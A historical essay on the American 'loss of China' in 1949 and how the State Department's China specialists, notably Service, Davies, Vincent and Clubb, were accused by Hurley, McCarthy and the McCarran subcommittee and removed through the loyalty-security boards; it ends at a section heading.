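# The "Who lost China" purge and officials' fear of appearing soft

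## The Communist victory in China and the American diplomats who reported on it

"Loss of China" is the American political phrase for the Communist victory in the Chinese civil war in 1949. It implies that China was America's to lose, and therefore that some American lost it. Within a few years, politicians had blamed a small group of State Department specialists who had foreseen the victory, and the department had forced out the best known of them. Many later officials and historians concluded that Washington punishes officials more for restraint toward a rival than for toughness. They have applied this lesson above all to Vietnam, and people have recently raised it again in arguments over China and artificial intelligence.

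Restraint here means recommending or choosing talks, delay, limits or withdrawal over pressure or force against a rival. A hawk is known for favouring pressure or force, and a dove for favouring conciliation. Officials appear soft when their superiors, Congress or the voters think them too lenient toward a rival, whatever the merits of the policy. An official can appear soft just by reporting that the other side is winning. The China Hands, who were American diplomats (and some soldiers and journalists) with expert knowledge of China in the 1940s, reported this and also gave advice, often in the same document. Their critics seldom distinguished the reporting from the advice.

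### The civil war

After 1916 China had no effective central government, and regional warlords divided the country. The Nationalist party, or Kuomintang, allied itself with the young Communist Party in the 1920s to reunite it. In 1927 Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalists' military leader, turned on his allies, and the two sides fought for about ten years. Japan's full-scale invasion in 1937 pushed them into a second alliance that neither trusted. Chiang's government retreated inland to Chongqing. The Communists, under Mao Zedong, expanded from Yan'an, a poor town in the north-west, and organised the peasants behind Japanese lines. Alexander notes in *1944* that Chiang's blockade of the Communists tied down about 400,000 of his best troops.

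Once the United States entered the war in December 1941, it became Chiang's main backer. It lent him money, promised him arms and sent General Joseph Stilwell to serve as his chief of staff. Japan had cut the land route through Burma, so supplies had to come by air from India, and little of the cargo reached Chiang's own forces. *Limited Aid from Allies* (1944), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post, said that nearly all of it went to the American air force or to Chinese units under Stilwell. Stilwell wanted Chiang to attack the Japanese, but Chiang was saving his troops for the fight he expected afterwards with the Communists. In October 1944 he got President Roosevelt to recall Stilwell.

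After Japan surrendered in August 1945, American aircraft carried tens of thousands of Nationalist soldiers into Japanese-held territory to accept the surrender. Soviet troops occupied Manchuria and, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian in *The Chinese Revolution of 1949*, left only when Communist forces were in place to claim it. General George Marshall tried throughout 1946 to broker a coalition government but failed. The Nationalists began the civil war with the larger and better-equipped army, but inflation, corruption and bad generalship wore it down. By the end of January 1949 the Communists held Manchuria and most of the north. They crossed the Yangtze in April. Mao proclaimed the People's Republic on 1 October, and by the end of the year Chiang was on Taiwan.

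### Four officers

John Paton Davies and John S. Service, both sons of American missionaries, grew up as friends in Sichuan. Davies, born in 1908, studied in Beijing and at Columbia, joined the Foreign Service and returned to Beijing for two years of language training. There he met Stilwell, then the American military attaché. When Stilwell took up his wartime command, he asked for Davies as his political adviser. ChinaFile's *The 'Breaking of an Honorable Career'* quotes the historian Bruce Cumings, who put Davies's memoranda of 1949 and 1950 on the conservative side of American policy toward East Asia.

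Service, a year younger, joined the Chongqing embassy in 1941. The next year he toured the north-west with a party of Chinese engineers and called on the missionary in every town where they stopped. He also heard Kuomintang officials privately estimate that only a quarter to a third of the taxes collected reached the government. In January 1943, on leave in Washington, he wrote a memorandum warning of an eventual civil war in which the Communists might be very hard to defeat, and he urged the department to send officers to Yan'an to observe the Communists. Stanley Hornbeck, the department's senior adviser on Asia, wrote "ridiculous" and "preposterous" in the margins. Service told this story in a 1977 interview. Much of what follows about his wartime service comes from excerpts of that interview in *The Civil War in China, Part II* (2013) and its companion part, both from ADST, an archive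 of American diplomats' oral histories.

John Carter Vincent was senior to both. He had served at the Chongqing embassy earlier in the war, but by August 1944 he was in Washington as chief of the Division of Chinese Affairs, where he received the field reports. He ran the whole Far Eastern office from 1945 to 1947 and helped draft Marshall's instructions, so he had a larger role in making policy than the other three.

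O. Edmund Clubb had the longest record of reporting on the Chinese Communists. As a vice-consul in Hankou in 1932, he wrote one of the first detailed American reports on the movement. He spent much of the war at distant posts, including Urumqi and Vladivostok, and was consul general in Beijing when the Communists took the city in January 1949. He stayed until the United States closed the consulate in 1950, so he reported on the party as a government, which the wartime visitors to Yan'an could not do.

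### The Dixie Mission and the dispatches

In January 1944 Davies proposed sending American observers to the Communist areas. Chiang resisted until June, when Vice-President Henry Wallace visited Chongqing with Vincent. The US Army Observation Group landed at Yan'an on 22 July under Colonel David Barrett, with Service as its political reporter. The Americans nicknamed it the Dixie Mission because it was going into rebel territory.

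Service was first struck by the morale in Yan'an, where people had very little but were sure they were winning, while people in Chongqing were just waiting for the war to end. Communist leaders gave the visitors day-long briefings, and Mao sometimes dropped in to chat in the evening. At the welcome dinner, Mao asked Service whether Washington might open a consulate in Yan'an. Mao said the military observers would leave when Japan surrendered, and that the danger of a Nationalist attack and civil war would be greatest then. In *The Ambassador in China (Gauss) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Gauss (1944) forwarded Service's note of the conversation and added that Chiang's government was unlikely to agree to a consulate.

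Davies flew up in October. One of the papers associated with his visit, available from Teaching American History as *Observations on the Struggle for Power in China*, contains both the forecast and the advice. Since 1937 the Communists had expanded from about 100,000 square kilometres and 1.5 million people to about 850,000 square kilometres and 90 million, which Davies attributed to mass support. Davies reasoned that Chiang could not legalise their party without risking his own hold on power, and that they could not disband their armies without inviting destruction. Chiang would therefore probably attack, but he could win only with foreign intervention on the scale of the Japanese invasion, which Davies thought unlikely. Davies wrote: "The Communists are in China to stay. And China's destiny is not Chiang's ..."

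Davies's advice was more cautious than his forecast. His first choice was to press the Kuomintang to reform so that it could survive as a serious partner in a coalition. If that failed, he thought the United States should limit its involvement with Chiang and begin "some cooperation" with the Communists, to draw them toward an independent position friendly to Washington. His reason was that he expected the Communists to become Soviet satellites if Soviet troops entered China before either plan had worked. In a separate memorandum to Stilwell's successor, General Albert Wedemeyer, he advised against abandoning Chiang at that point.

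The forecast did not imply any one policy. A hawk could have accepted every figure in the dispatch and concluded that the United States should either intervene on a huge scale or withdraw. Davies later complained that his accusers confused the forecast with advice, and treated what he and his colleagues had predicted as what they had "willed and plotted to bring about."

Service and his colleagues went further in February 1945. While Ambassador Patrick Hurley, who had replaced Gauss and who backed Chiang, was away in Washington, the embassy's political officers sent a joint telegram. Service (1981) recalled in *Oral History Interview with John S. Service* that he wrote the first draft. The officers recommended that Roosevelt tell Chiang plainly that the United States would supply and work with the Communists and any other group able to help against Japan. The acting secretary of state forwarded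 the telegram to the White House with a covering note that praised its account of the dangers as very clear (State Department, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, 1945), and the officers' superiors did not treat it as insubordination.

Roosevelt sided with Hurley, and the United States continued to arm only Chiang. Marshall later pursued a coalition, which had been Davies's first preference. Washington never tried the officers' more daring proposal, to arm the Communists against Japan, so it cannot have caused Chiang's defeat. Service had already had a hint of Washington's position late in 1944, when he showed his map of the Communist areas to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's close adviser. Hopkins told him that most of what he said was probably true, but that the only Chinese whom Americans knew was Chiang Kai-shek.

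### Where they were right and wrong

The officers were right about the balance of forces. They foresaw the civil war and understood why peasants supported the Communists and were deserting the Nationalists, and Davies predicted the Communist victory five years before it happened. They were much less accurate about what kind of people the Communists were.

In August 1944 Service reported that the Communists seemed sincerely to want democracy and a long, peaceful road to socialism. His embassy disagreed, and Chase (1944) summarised the difference for Washington in *Memorandum by Mr. Augustus S. Chase of the Division of Chinese Affairs*. The embassy thought that the party's moderation was probably meant to gain time, and that its real aim was to control China at the right moment. The embassy's view proved more accurate. Service asked the Communist leaders whether a civil war might drive them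 to confiscate landlords' property, and he reported in *Excerpts from Memorandum by Mr. John S. Service* that every one of them emphatically denied it, but within about two years they were confiscating it. Alexander argues in *The Dixie Mission* that Mao was already certain that the party had to radicalise the peasants to survive. Raymond Ludden, who had travelled through the guerrilla areas, called Communist political practice "liberal democratic", a judgment that Davies (1945) passed on in *Memorandum by the Second Secretary of Embassy in China (Davies)*.

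Service was also too ready to believe his hosts, accepting the gist of their military claims before he had seen anything in the field. When Gauss sent Service's report to Washington, he warned that the claims looked exaggerated and that the Communists had fought no battle comparable to the great Nationalist campaigns.

It is harder to judge who was right about the Chinese Communists' ties to the Soviet Union. Davies reported from Moscow in 1945 that a Nationalist diplomat who detested the Communists believed Mao's group did not take its direction from Russia. In *Memorandum by Mr. Everett F. Drumright*, Davies's warier colleague Everett Drumright expected the Communists to look to the Soviet Union for help and foresaw a Soviet-sponsored regime in Manchuria. Mao seemed to settle the matter in Drumright's favour in June 1949, when he announced that China would "lean to one side", meaning the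 Soviet side, but about ten years later the two countries fell out bitterly. Davies had seen a real independence in Mao's party, but he misjudged how soon it would show and whether American friendship could bring it out. He admitted in his autobiography that he had underrated both the party's commitment to ideology and Mao's skill in using it, and Barrett admitted something similar in his memoir.

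These were serious errors of judgment, but they were not hidden. Gauss and the embassy staff corrected Service in covering letters, which officials in Washington received with his reports.

### The White Paper and the dispute over aid

By the summer of 1949 the Truman administration had faced years of criticism over China, and had mostly kept quiet about Chiang's failings for fear of helping to bring him down. On 5 August it published its defence, a volume of 1,054 pages of narrative and documents that soon became known as the China White Paper. Secretary of State Dean Acheson set out the argument in an introductory letter. Acheson (1949) wrote in *Dean Acheson's 'White Paper' on China (1949)* that the outcome of the civil war was "beyond the control of the government of the United States", and that nothing the country could have done "within the reasonable limits of its capabilities" would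 have changed it. The Nationalist armies, he wrote, "did not have to be defeated, they disintegrated." He added that, according to American military observers, the Nationalists had not lost a single battle in 1948 for lack of arms or ammunition.

Within three weeks, the Republican senators Bridges, Kenneth Wherry and William Knowland and the Democrat Pat McCarran answered with a memorandum calling the White Paper a whitewash of a "wishful, do-nothing policy" (Bridges, 1949, *Bi-Partisan Senate Group Calls White Paper 'Alibi', Urges More Aid for China*). They argued that Marshall, as a mediator, could put pressure only on Chiang, because Chiang depended on American weapons, while the Russians had given the Communists captured Japanese ones. When the talks failed, Marshall blamed both sides but penalised only Chiang, with an arms embargo that lasted almost a year, until the summer of 1947.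 The senators also attacked the State Department's total of $1,596 million in grants. It included more than $470 million in United Nations relief, some of which had gone to Communist areas, and $300 million for disarming Japanese troops and sending them home. Chiang's government put the vital arms and ammunition it had actually received at $110 million.

The senators were partly right, since the embargo was real and relief supplies were not weapons. But the embargo ended more than a year before the great Nationalist defeats of late 1948, and the senators' confidence that China was "not lost yet" lasted only a few months. The findings of Wedemeyer, the best-known advocate of more help, also support their case only in part. Truman sent him back to China in 1947, he recommended generous aid, and the administration neither published his report nor followed it. Yet in the passages reprinted in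 China Heritage's *Watching China Watching (VII)*, Wedemeyer also described a government that had lost the people's faith through repression and corruption and whose control was gradually disintegrating.

Most historians agree more with Acheson than with the senators. They generally attribute the collapse to Chiang's misgovernment and military mistakes, and doubt that any aid Congress was likely to approve would have saved him on the mainland. Acheson's statement is easier to defend because he limited it to what the United States could reasonably have done. Davies had already said that going beyond those limits would mean an intervention as large as Japan's, and few of the critics asked for that.

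Historians have recently judged Chiang less harshly. In a 2016 history that China Heritage quotes, the writer John Pomfret points out that Chiang's armies suffered 90 per cent of the Chinese casualties in fighting Japan, and that the United States did not keep many of its promises to send him weapons and gold. Pomfret also rejects the view that Washington missed a chance of good relations with Mao, since documents from Chinese archives show that Mao was not ready for them. Historians still argue about the truce that Marshall pressed on Chiang in Manchuria in June 1946, when Nationalist troops were advancing. Chiang later blamed it for his defeat, but his supply lines were already badly stretched, and nobody can be sure how much further his army would have got. The truce and the embargo were decisions for Marshall and Truman, and of the four officers only Vincent was close enough to such decisions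 to influence them.

The White Paper failed almost completely as politics. Mao used it as proof of American designs on China. In a statement that the American chargé relayed to Washington in *The Chargé in China (Clark) to the Secretary of State* (Clark, 1949), the Nationalist government expressed satisfaction that the Americans now agreed that the Chinese Communists were tools of Moscow. An annex also hurt the China Hands. The department wanted to show that it had not been blind to events, so it called Service to Washington to compile extracts from the wartime field reports, arranged by subject and with the authors' names attached. He and his colleagues were pleased to have it on record that they had been right. But Gauss, his former ambassador, told him that naming them was a great mistake, and Service came to agree. In the ADST excerpt of his 1977 interview, he recalled that the annex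 had supplied ammunition for the attacks on him and his colleagues.

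## How the defeat became an accusation against named officials

The search for culprits began almost five years before the defeat. Patrick Hurley, an Oklahoma lawyer who had been Herbert Hoover's secretary of war, went to China in 1944 to unite the Nationalists and Communists against Japan. That November he flew to Yan'an and signed a draft coalition agreement with Mao, which Chiang rejected. By the end of December the Communists had set four new conditions for further talks. Hurley could not at first explain why their position had hardened, but in a report that the State Department later published, he wrote that he had found the cause "within our own ranks".

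Hurley had some grounds for blaming American army and intelligence officers. In December 1944 they had sounded out the Communists about joint operations against the Japanese without telling him. He soon blamed the diplomats as well. He reported that some of them believed Chiang had made a deal with Japan and that his government would collapse without one. In February 1945 he reminded the State Department that these "stock arguments" had not impressed him, and he attributed them to imperialists, the Chinese Communists and others who did not want China united. The evidence for a deal was thin, and Hurley was entitled to reject that claim, but he also judged the forecast of collapse by who else was making it.

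Alexander's *Hurley Sees a Conspiracy* traces Hurley's belief in a worldwide Soviet plot to these weeks, although he kept trusting Stalin's assurances about China into the spring. The embassy officers' joint telegram of February 1945 angered him most, because they had sent it while he was away. Hurley got Service recalled in April. Davies had already left in a hurry. Service remembered in the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview* that he had warned the chief of personnel about Hurley's attitude toward the Foreign Service.

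### The Amerasia arrests

Back in Washington, Service met Philip Jaffe, who edited a small journal of Far Eastern affairs called Amerasia and was a friend of Earl Browder, the leader of the American Communist Party. Service lent him copies of about eight of his own reports, not knowing that the FBI was watching Jaffe. Earlier that year an analyst at the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, had noticed an article in Amerasia almost identical to his own report on Thailand. Agents broke into the journal's offices in March and found hundreds of classified documents. On 6 June the FBI arrested Jaffe, Service and four others, including Emmanuel Larsen of the State Department and Andrew Roth, a lieutenant in naval intelligence.

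Prosecutors found no evidence that anyone had passed the papers directly to a foreign power, so they sought charges only of unauthorised possession and transmission. In August the grand jury voted unanimously not to indict Service. Alexander, in *An Illusion of Omnipotence*, writes that the jurors thought him guilty of nothing worse than indiscretion. The jury indicted Jaffe, Larsen and Roth, but Larsen's lawyer learned that FBI agents had illegally entered his client's home. The Justice Department feared losing its evidence, so it settled for fines of $2,500 for Jaffe and $500 for Larsen, and dropped the case against Roth. Critics of American policy in China later called this a cover-up.

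The number of documents also kept the case alive. In 1970 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published 315 of them with a long introduction, which Taiwan Today published as *The Amerasia papers Introduction* (1970). Service had written more than a hundred of the 315, far more than he had lent. In the interview excerpted by ADST, he recalled that some of the copies in Jaffe's files had Larsen's fingerprints on them, so at least part of the leak had come through Larsen.

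Historians still disagree about Service's conduct. Harvey Klehr and Ronald Radosh, in *The Amerasia Spy Case* (1996), conclude that he was not a spy but stress how reckless he was. He gave official papers to Jaffe, a near-stranger with obvious Communist ties who was then discussing whether to supply Soviet intelligence. Klehr and Radosh also use FBI wiretaps to show that the Washington fixer Thomas Corcoran lobbied Justice Department officials to have Service cleared. Lynne Joiner, in *Honorable Survivor* (2009), portrays Service as a loyal officer who briefed a journalist, as diplomats often did, and whose enemies then persecuted him for years.

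A letter Service wrote to Vincent in May 1951 partly supports both accounts. In the letter, reproduced by Service (1981) in *John S. Service Oral History Interview, Appendicies*, he explained that Lauchlin Currie, a former White House aide, could have testified about why Service gave background information to writers, but refused. Service and his lawyer then played down that part of the story and avoided questions that might have forced them to name people. So Service was less than candid with his investigators, as Klehr and Radosh suspect, but he was withholding information about official encouragement to brief the press, not espionage.

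### Hurley's resignation

Hurley resigned on 26 November 1945 and gave his letter to the press the next day, without warning President Truman. According to *FAILURE ALLEGED*, a New Zealand newspaper's account, he said that he agreed entirely with Truman's policy, but that career diplomats in the lower ranks were frustrating it and had sided with the Communists. In London, The Spectator's *Communism in the State Department* (1945) treated sympathy with Communism as a novel charge against American diplomats.

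Hurley testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December. He named seven officers: Service, Vincent, Davies, Fulton Freeman, Arthur Ringwalt, John Emmerson and George Atcheson, who had signed the February telegram. He accused the officers of telling the Communists about Allied landing plans, assuring them that he did not speak for the United States, and advising them not to merge their army with Chiang's unless the Communists were given control.

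Secretary of State James Byrnes replied that an officer in charge of a mission had a duty to report fully, and that neither Atcheson nor Service had shown "the slightest disloyalty". His department cabled the passage to Atcheson in Tokyo in *The Secretary of State to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers* (Byrnes, 1945) and added that "the incident may now be considered closed." Atcheson (1945) protested that he had never even seen Mao. He said the embassy's correspondence with Communist commanders had consisted of thanking them for rescuing American airmen.

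Byrnes also asked Green Hackworth, the department's legal adviser, to look for evidence. Hurley had testified that a State Department paper of January 1945 gave American forces the right to arm the Communists if they met them on landing in China. He said that he saw Communist troops moving toward a port soon afterwards, and concluded that someone had told them the plan. Hackworth found the paper, in which Vincent had written that it would be "impolitic" to rearm the Communists. If American forces landed, Vincent suggested, they should be ready to arm any Chinese troops who could fight the Japanese effectively, and should tell Chiang's military authorities so. The idea of American landings was not secret, because Communist generals had been discussing it with Service since the summer of 1944, and much of the press had been discussing it too. In March 1946 Hackworth reported that he had found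 no evidence for any of the three charges.

Hackworth's report was an internal document, and the senators never published their own verdict. According to the Manawatu Standard (1945), Senator Bridges told reporters that the committee would issue no statement because its members did not want to act while Byrnes was abroad. Hurley therefore left the hearings with his charges neither proven nor publicly refuted. He could also use them to explain why his mission had failed. Buhite (1967), in *Patrick J. Hurley and American policy toward China*, thinks he needed such an explanation because he was too proud to admit defeat and looked for scapegoats. Republicans gained an issue, although most made little of it while Chiang still seemed to be winning.

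### The China lobby and the White Paper

The people who kept making the charge after 1945 became known as the China lobby, a loose network of politicians, publishers, business people and Nationalist Chinese agents that pressed for American support of Chiang. It included Henry Luce, the publisher of Time and Life, who was born in China to missionary parents, and Walter Judd, a Republican congressman who had been a medical missionary there. In 1944 Alfred Kohlberg, who imported Chinese textiles, began comparing articles from the Institute of Pacific Relations, a private research body, with those in the Communist press, and he took agreement between them as a sign that Communists might be directing the institute.

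Many of the lobby's members sincerely believed that Washington was abandoning an ally, while the Nationalist government wanted money and weapons. Some early charges were fairly mild. In *OUR ALLY CHINA*, a wartime speech in Time, the speaker complained that people in the War and State Departments approved and even inspired propaganda against Chiang's government, but the first reason he gave for this was a disagreement over how to fight Japan.

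Some of the later material came from Chiang's secret service. Reporters told Service in early 1951 that intelligence reports from Taiwan had gone to senators, and that the Library of Congress was translating them. The library would not show him the reports because it worked only for Congress. Service says in the ADST excerpts that soon afterwards the broadcaster Fulton Lewis was spreading a story that Service had had an affair with Zhou Enlai's secretary.

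From August 1949 the critics could also quote the signed dispatches in the White Paper. Bridges and his fellow senators still spoke mainly of error. Hurley went further, calling the White Paper an alibi for pro-Communists who had engineered the overthrow of an ally. In a television broadcast in January 1950, he blamed Chiang's defeats directly on "the stand taken by pro-Communist American diplomats" six years earlier, as *Pro-Reds Among U.S. Diplomats Blamed For Change In China* (1950) reported. He also said that these diplomats had thought they could do business with the Communists and were now learning otherwise. Hurley did not distinguish such naivety from treason.

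### McCarthy and the Tydings committee

On 9 February 1950, Joseph McCarthy, a little-known Republican senator from Wisconsin, said in a speech at Wheeling, West Virginia, that he had a list of 205 Communists who were still shaping policy in the State Department. He soon changed the number to 57, and then to 81. He never published the list, and the 81 cases came largely from old security files. Four committees of the previous, Republican-controlled Congress had already examined those files without naming a single disloyal employee. One of their own investigators, Congressman Bartel Jonkman, had reported in August 1948 that the department had removed its subversives.

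Service was on leave in California before taking up a post in India. He went to the Berkeley public library every day to read the New York Times, and found that none of the 81 cases matched him. The department told him to sail. His ship had reached Japan when the radio operator asked him at supper whether he was John Stewart Service, because people in Washington were talking about him. A telegram calling him home followed within a day or two.

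From March to July 1950, a Senate subcommittee under Millard Tydings, a conservative Democrat, examined McCarthy's charges. McCarthy staked his case on Owen Lattimore, a scholar of Central Asia at Johns Hopkins University, whom he called the top Russian agent in the country. Lattimore had never held a regular State Department post. The main witness against him, the former Communist editor Louis Budenz, had never met Lattimore and was repeating what he said party officials had told him.

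Lattimore fought back fiercely. Service and his lawyer thought this had cost Lattimore support, and chose to stay calm and admit some indiscretion over Amerasia. On the last day of Service's testimony, the senators questioned him in closed session about a transcript from an FBI microphone in Jaffe's hotel room. According to the transcript, Service told Jaffe that something he had said about military plans was secret. Service answered that the transcript was garbled and included things he could not have said. The Justice Department told him the original no longer existed, so nobody could check the transcript against it.

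In July the Democratic majority rejected Hurley's charges, cleared Service of disloyalty and denounced McCarthy's claims as a fraud and a hoax. Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the two Republican members, also cleared Service but thought the wider inquiry incomplete. The Senate then spent days arguing over whether to accept the majority's report. Tydings had answered McCarthy in such partisan terms that Republicans could easily call the report a whitewash. McCarthy had produced no Communist in the State Department, but by then he was one of the best-known politicians in the country.

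### The McCarran hearings

Pat McCarran, a Democrat, led a more methodical inquiry. His Senate Internal Security Subcommittee spent much of 1951 and 1952 investigating the Institute of Pacific Relations, which had brought together nearly everyone in the United States who wrote about modern Asia, including some Communists. McCarran's staff seized the institute's old files from a barn in Massachusetts, and former Communists testified about the people named in them. The investigators used the same method as Kohlberg, but they also had subpoenas. They established who had written to whom, who had recommended whom for a job, and whose opinions had at some point matched the Communist Party's.

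In 1952 the subcommittee concluded that Lattimore had been "a conscious, articulate instrument of the Soviet conspiracy", and that he and Vincent had helped to turn American policy in the Chinese Communists' favour. The Washington Post replied in an editorial that "China was lost by the Chinese." The hearings established that Communists had been active in the institute, but not that the institute had changed American policy, still less that American policy had decided the civil war.

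Scholars learned to keep records in self-defence. According to ChinaFile, the Harvard historian John Fairbank compiled a 22-page booklet of his past statements about the Chinese Communists because he could no longer remember everything he had said or when. His colleague Edwin Reischauer, who worked on Japan and whose loyalty nobody was questioning, objected that this would push scholars into an artificial consistency.

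### From forecast to wish

The same subcommittee's 1970 introduction to the Amerasia papers is the accusers' most careful reading of the dispatches. Its treatment of one of them, a 13-page report Service wrote in June 1944 on the Kuomintang and American policy, shows how the argument worked. Service described corruption "unprecedented in scale and openness", falling morale and a leadership that cared mostly about keeping power. He wrote that "we might welcome the fall of the Kuomintang" if a progressive government able to unify China and help fight Japan could immediately replace it.

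No such government existed, and Service did not propose to wait for one. He asked whether the United States should stand by while China disintegrated or do what it legitimately could to stop it, and he favored trying to stop it. He recommended that Washington end its unconditional promises to Chiang, press for democratic reform, stay on friendly terms with Kuomintang liberals, the minor parties and the Communists, and send observers to the fighting fronts.

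In a text reprinted by Taiwan Today, the subcommittee summed up Service's position: "In the fall of Chiang's Nationalists he saw the salvation of the Chinese people." This summary leaves out the condition and the proposal to prevent the collapse, so Service appears to predict the government's fall and welcome it. The subcommittee attributed this attitude to his character. It said that Service, who was born in China, was "thinking" Chinese rather than American and had therefore put his own preference above his country's declared policy.

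Some of the subcommittee's criticism was fair. Service did trust Communist claims more readily than Nationalist ones, and Gauss told Washington at the time that one of Service's forecasts of collapse was "excessively pessimistic". These were good reasons to doubt Service's judgment. But the subcommittee could conclude that he was disloyal only by treating his advice to change a policy as a betrayal of it, although giving such advice was part of his job.

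Officials' past contact with the Communists also came to look suspect. The army had sent Service to Yan'an to talk to them. Service (1944), in *Comments of Chairman Mao Tse-tung and General Chou*, noted that Zhou Enlai had "dropped in informally, stayed to lunch" and gone on talking for some time. In 1944 this was useful access to a possible ally's leaders. By 1950 Zhou was the foreign minister of a hostile state, and the notes could look like evidence of friendship.

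By June 1951 the accusation had reached people far senior to the officers. McCarthy told the Senate that General Marshall had served "a conspiracy so immense" that it dwarfed any earlier one in history. He argued that error could not explain the result, because some honest mistakes would have worked in America's favour.

### Why many people believed it

Events seemed to support the accusers, and gave even voters who knew nothing about the Kuomintang reason to ask who had let them happen. Truman announced in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, years earlier than most American experts expected. Mao proclaimed the People's Republic a week later. In January 1950 a jury convicted Alger Hiss, a former State Department official who had been at the Yalta conference, of perjury for denying that he had given government papers to a Soviet courier. Acheson said publicly that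 he would not turn his back on Hiss. British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for atomic espionage a week before McCarthy spoke at Wheeling. North Korea invaded the South in June, during the Tydings hearings, and by November Chinese troops were killing Americans.

Soviet intelligence had also recruited dozens of Americans in wartime Washington, and a few of them had worked on China. Soviet cables confirmed this. American codebreakers had been reading parts of them since the 1940s in a secret project called Venona, which the government made public only in 1995. The cables mention Solomon Adler, the Treasury's representative in Chongqing, whose scathing critique of Chiang's economic ideas Service had forwarded to army intelligence in 1944. T. A. Bisson, who wrote for the Institute of Pacific Relations and sat on Amerasia's board, gave government papers to a Soviet contact. The cables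 also mention Currie, although historians dispute how much he knowingly gave away.

The Venona cables show that there was a Soviet spy ring in Washington, but none identifies Service, Davies, Vincent or Clubb as a source. Defenders of the China Hands who dismissed all talk of infiltration were wrong, as were accusers who treated infiltration elsewhere in the government as proof against these four. Neither side could have settled the matter at the time because Venona was secret. The people who suspected a spy ring knew the names only of diplomats who had written about China.

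### Why the blame stuck

The defeat in China had a clear date, whereas policy failures often have neither a clear date nor an obvious author. China had a friendly government in 1948 and a hostile one at the end of 1949, a change anyone could see on a map. The Nationalists' gradual loss of the countryside over the previous ten years had produced specialist reports but little public anger.

It also left a written record, because the Foreign Service required its officers to write down what they saw and advised. The White Paper, the Amerasia seizures and the institute's files then made this writing public. Years later, accusers could quote fragments of it to people who knew that the Communists had won. Officials who had given their advice aloud, or had given none, were much harder to attack.

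The documents named the officials who wrote them. Roosevelt, Truman and Marshall were responsible for the policy, but Roosevelt was dead and the other two could defend themselves. A second secretary of embassy was easier to attack because he had no voters and few powerful friends. The accusers could, however, forgive a harsh account of Chiang's government if the writer still wanted to support its fight. General Wedemeyer had signed such an account, and McCarthy praised him because he had recommended more aid.

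Finally, the Republicans had a motive. They had lost five presidential elections in a row, including the 1948 election, which almost everyone had predicted they would win. They shared responsibility for policy in Europe because their leaders had voted for the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance. Truman had never brought them into China policy in the same way, so they could attack it without attacking themselves. McCarran's involvement shows that the accusation could also attract Democrats, and once it had, the administration could no longer count on its own party to protect the men who had written the reports.

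## How the loyalty boards removed the China specialists

The four officers' careers ended under the loyalty-security programme, the rules by which the government investigated and dismissed its own employees from 1947 into the 1950s. No court convicted any of the four, and no Senate committee had the power to dismiss them. President Truman began the programme in March 1947, almost three years before McCarthy spoke at Wheeling. Republicans had just won control of Congress after a campaign that emphasised the issue of Communists in government, and Truman hoped to deal with the problem on his own terms.

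### The boards and their powers

Most cases began with the FBI. Truman's *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) required departments to send the bureau the names of all their employees to check against its records. If the check turned up something unfavourable, agents could investigate fully, and their file went to a board inside the employee's own department. Conrad Snow, who chaired the State Department's Loyalty Security Board from 1947 to 1952, described its procedure in *Report on Loyalty Security Performance*. Three senior officers, who all had other jobs as well, read each file. They could clear the employee on the file alone or send him written questions to answer under oath. If they were still in doubt, they had to bring charges and hold a hearing before they could recommend dismissal.

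New information could reopen a case at any time, even if the accuser offered nothing to support it. *Conrad E. Snow Oral History Interview* (McKinzie, 1976) records Snow's account of McCarthy saying publicly that a department employee was associating with a Communist. Snow went to the senator's office to ask for the Communist's name and learned that McCarthy had lost the slip of paper. Service recalled in the Foreign Service Journal (2014) that each new accusation against him forced the department to start again.

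An employee facing charges could bring a lawyer and call witnesses. He had a right to know the charges, but only in as much detail as the department thought security allowed. The FBI could withhold its informants' names even from the department, so a board might not know who they were. The best-known test of these rules was *Bailey v. Richardson et al*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1950. Nobody had testified against Dorothy Bailey, a federal employee, at her hearing before the Loyalty Review Board. According to Cetient's *Bailey v. Richardson*, she had brought affidavits from about 70 people who knew her, and an earlier board had relied on confidential FBI reports. The judges upheld her dismissal. The Supreme Court divided evenly in 1951, which let their ruling stand.

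The State Department's deputy under secretary for administration approved clearances. An employee who lost could appeal to the secretary of state and then, in a loyalty case, to the Loyalty Review Board, which was part of the Civil Service Commission and oversaw all the departments' boards. Truman's order gave the Review Board authority over people whom a department had recommended for dismissal, but under its own regulations it also checked decisions in the employee's favour, a procedure it called post-audit. It could send a case back, or take it over, hold a new hearing and recommend dismissal itself.

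The secretary of state did not have to follow that recommendation. He could also use the McCarran rider, a clause Congress attached to the department's budget each year, to dismiss anyone "in his absolute discretion" if he thought it in the country's interest. Snow's board had already used the rider against ten employees in 1947, before the loyalty programme was fully working.

### Three standards of proof

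Truman's 1947 order allowed removal for disloyalty only where "reasonable grounds exist for belief that the person involved is disloyal". Snow's board had to consider all the evidence and positively believe that the employee was disloyal. If its members merely felt uneasy about a file, they had to clear the employee of disloyalty, though they could still call him a security risk. From the beginning, the board had needed only a reasonable doubt to do that, and Snow thought this made it much easier to rule someone a security risk than to rule him disloyal. By December 1952 the board had made 30 adverse decisions, only three of them on loyalty grounds.

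On 28 April 1951 Truman also lowered the standard of proof for removing employees as disloyal. The new order, *Executive Order 10241* (Truman Library), allowed a board to remove an employee if "there is a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved". Reasonable doubt, which protects the defendant in a criminal trial, now counted against the employee, and Snow wrote that the department now got the benefit of the doubt. His board soon found against three employees whom it could not have called disloyal under the old test, or at least not as easily.

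The change also reopened cases that employees thought they had won. On 23 May the Review Board told departments to rejudge anyone still employed who had lost before a board and then won on appeal. The instruction appears in Hall Approved's *Jason v. Summerfield, Postmaster General*, a lawsuit over one such case. Service remembered that the State Department had to reconsider everybody. A year later Carlisle Humelsine, the deputy under secretary in charge of the programme, was planning to add at least 12 members to Snow's board to reduce its backlog (*Reorganization of the Loyalty Security Board*, 1952).

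President Eisenhower replaced Truman's system with Executive Order 10450, which took effect on 27 May 1953. Department heads now had to decide whether keeping an employee was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". An employee could lose his job even if nobody doubted his loyalty, because he also had to be reliable, trustworthy and of good conduct. If his superiors were unsure about any of this, they were supposed to let him go. The order abolished the Loyalty Review Board, but Section 4 required departments to reconsider every employee who had gone through a full investigation under the 1947 order (ODNI, *EO 10450*). At the State Department that meant several hundred people, nearly all of whom Snow's board had cleared.

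### Service

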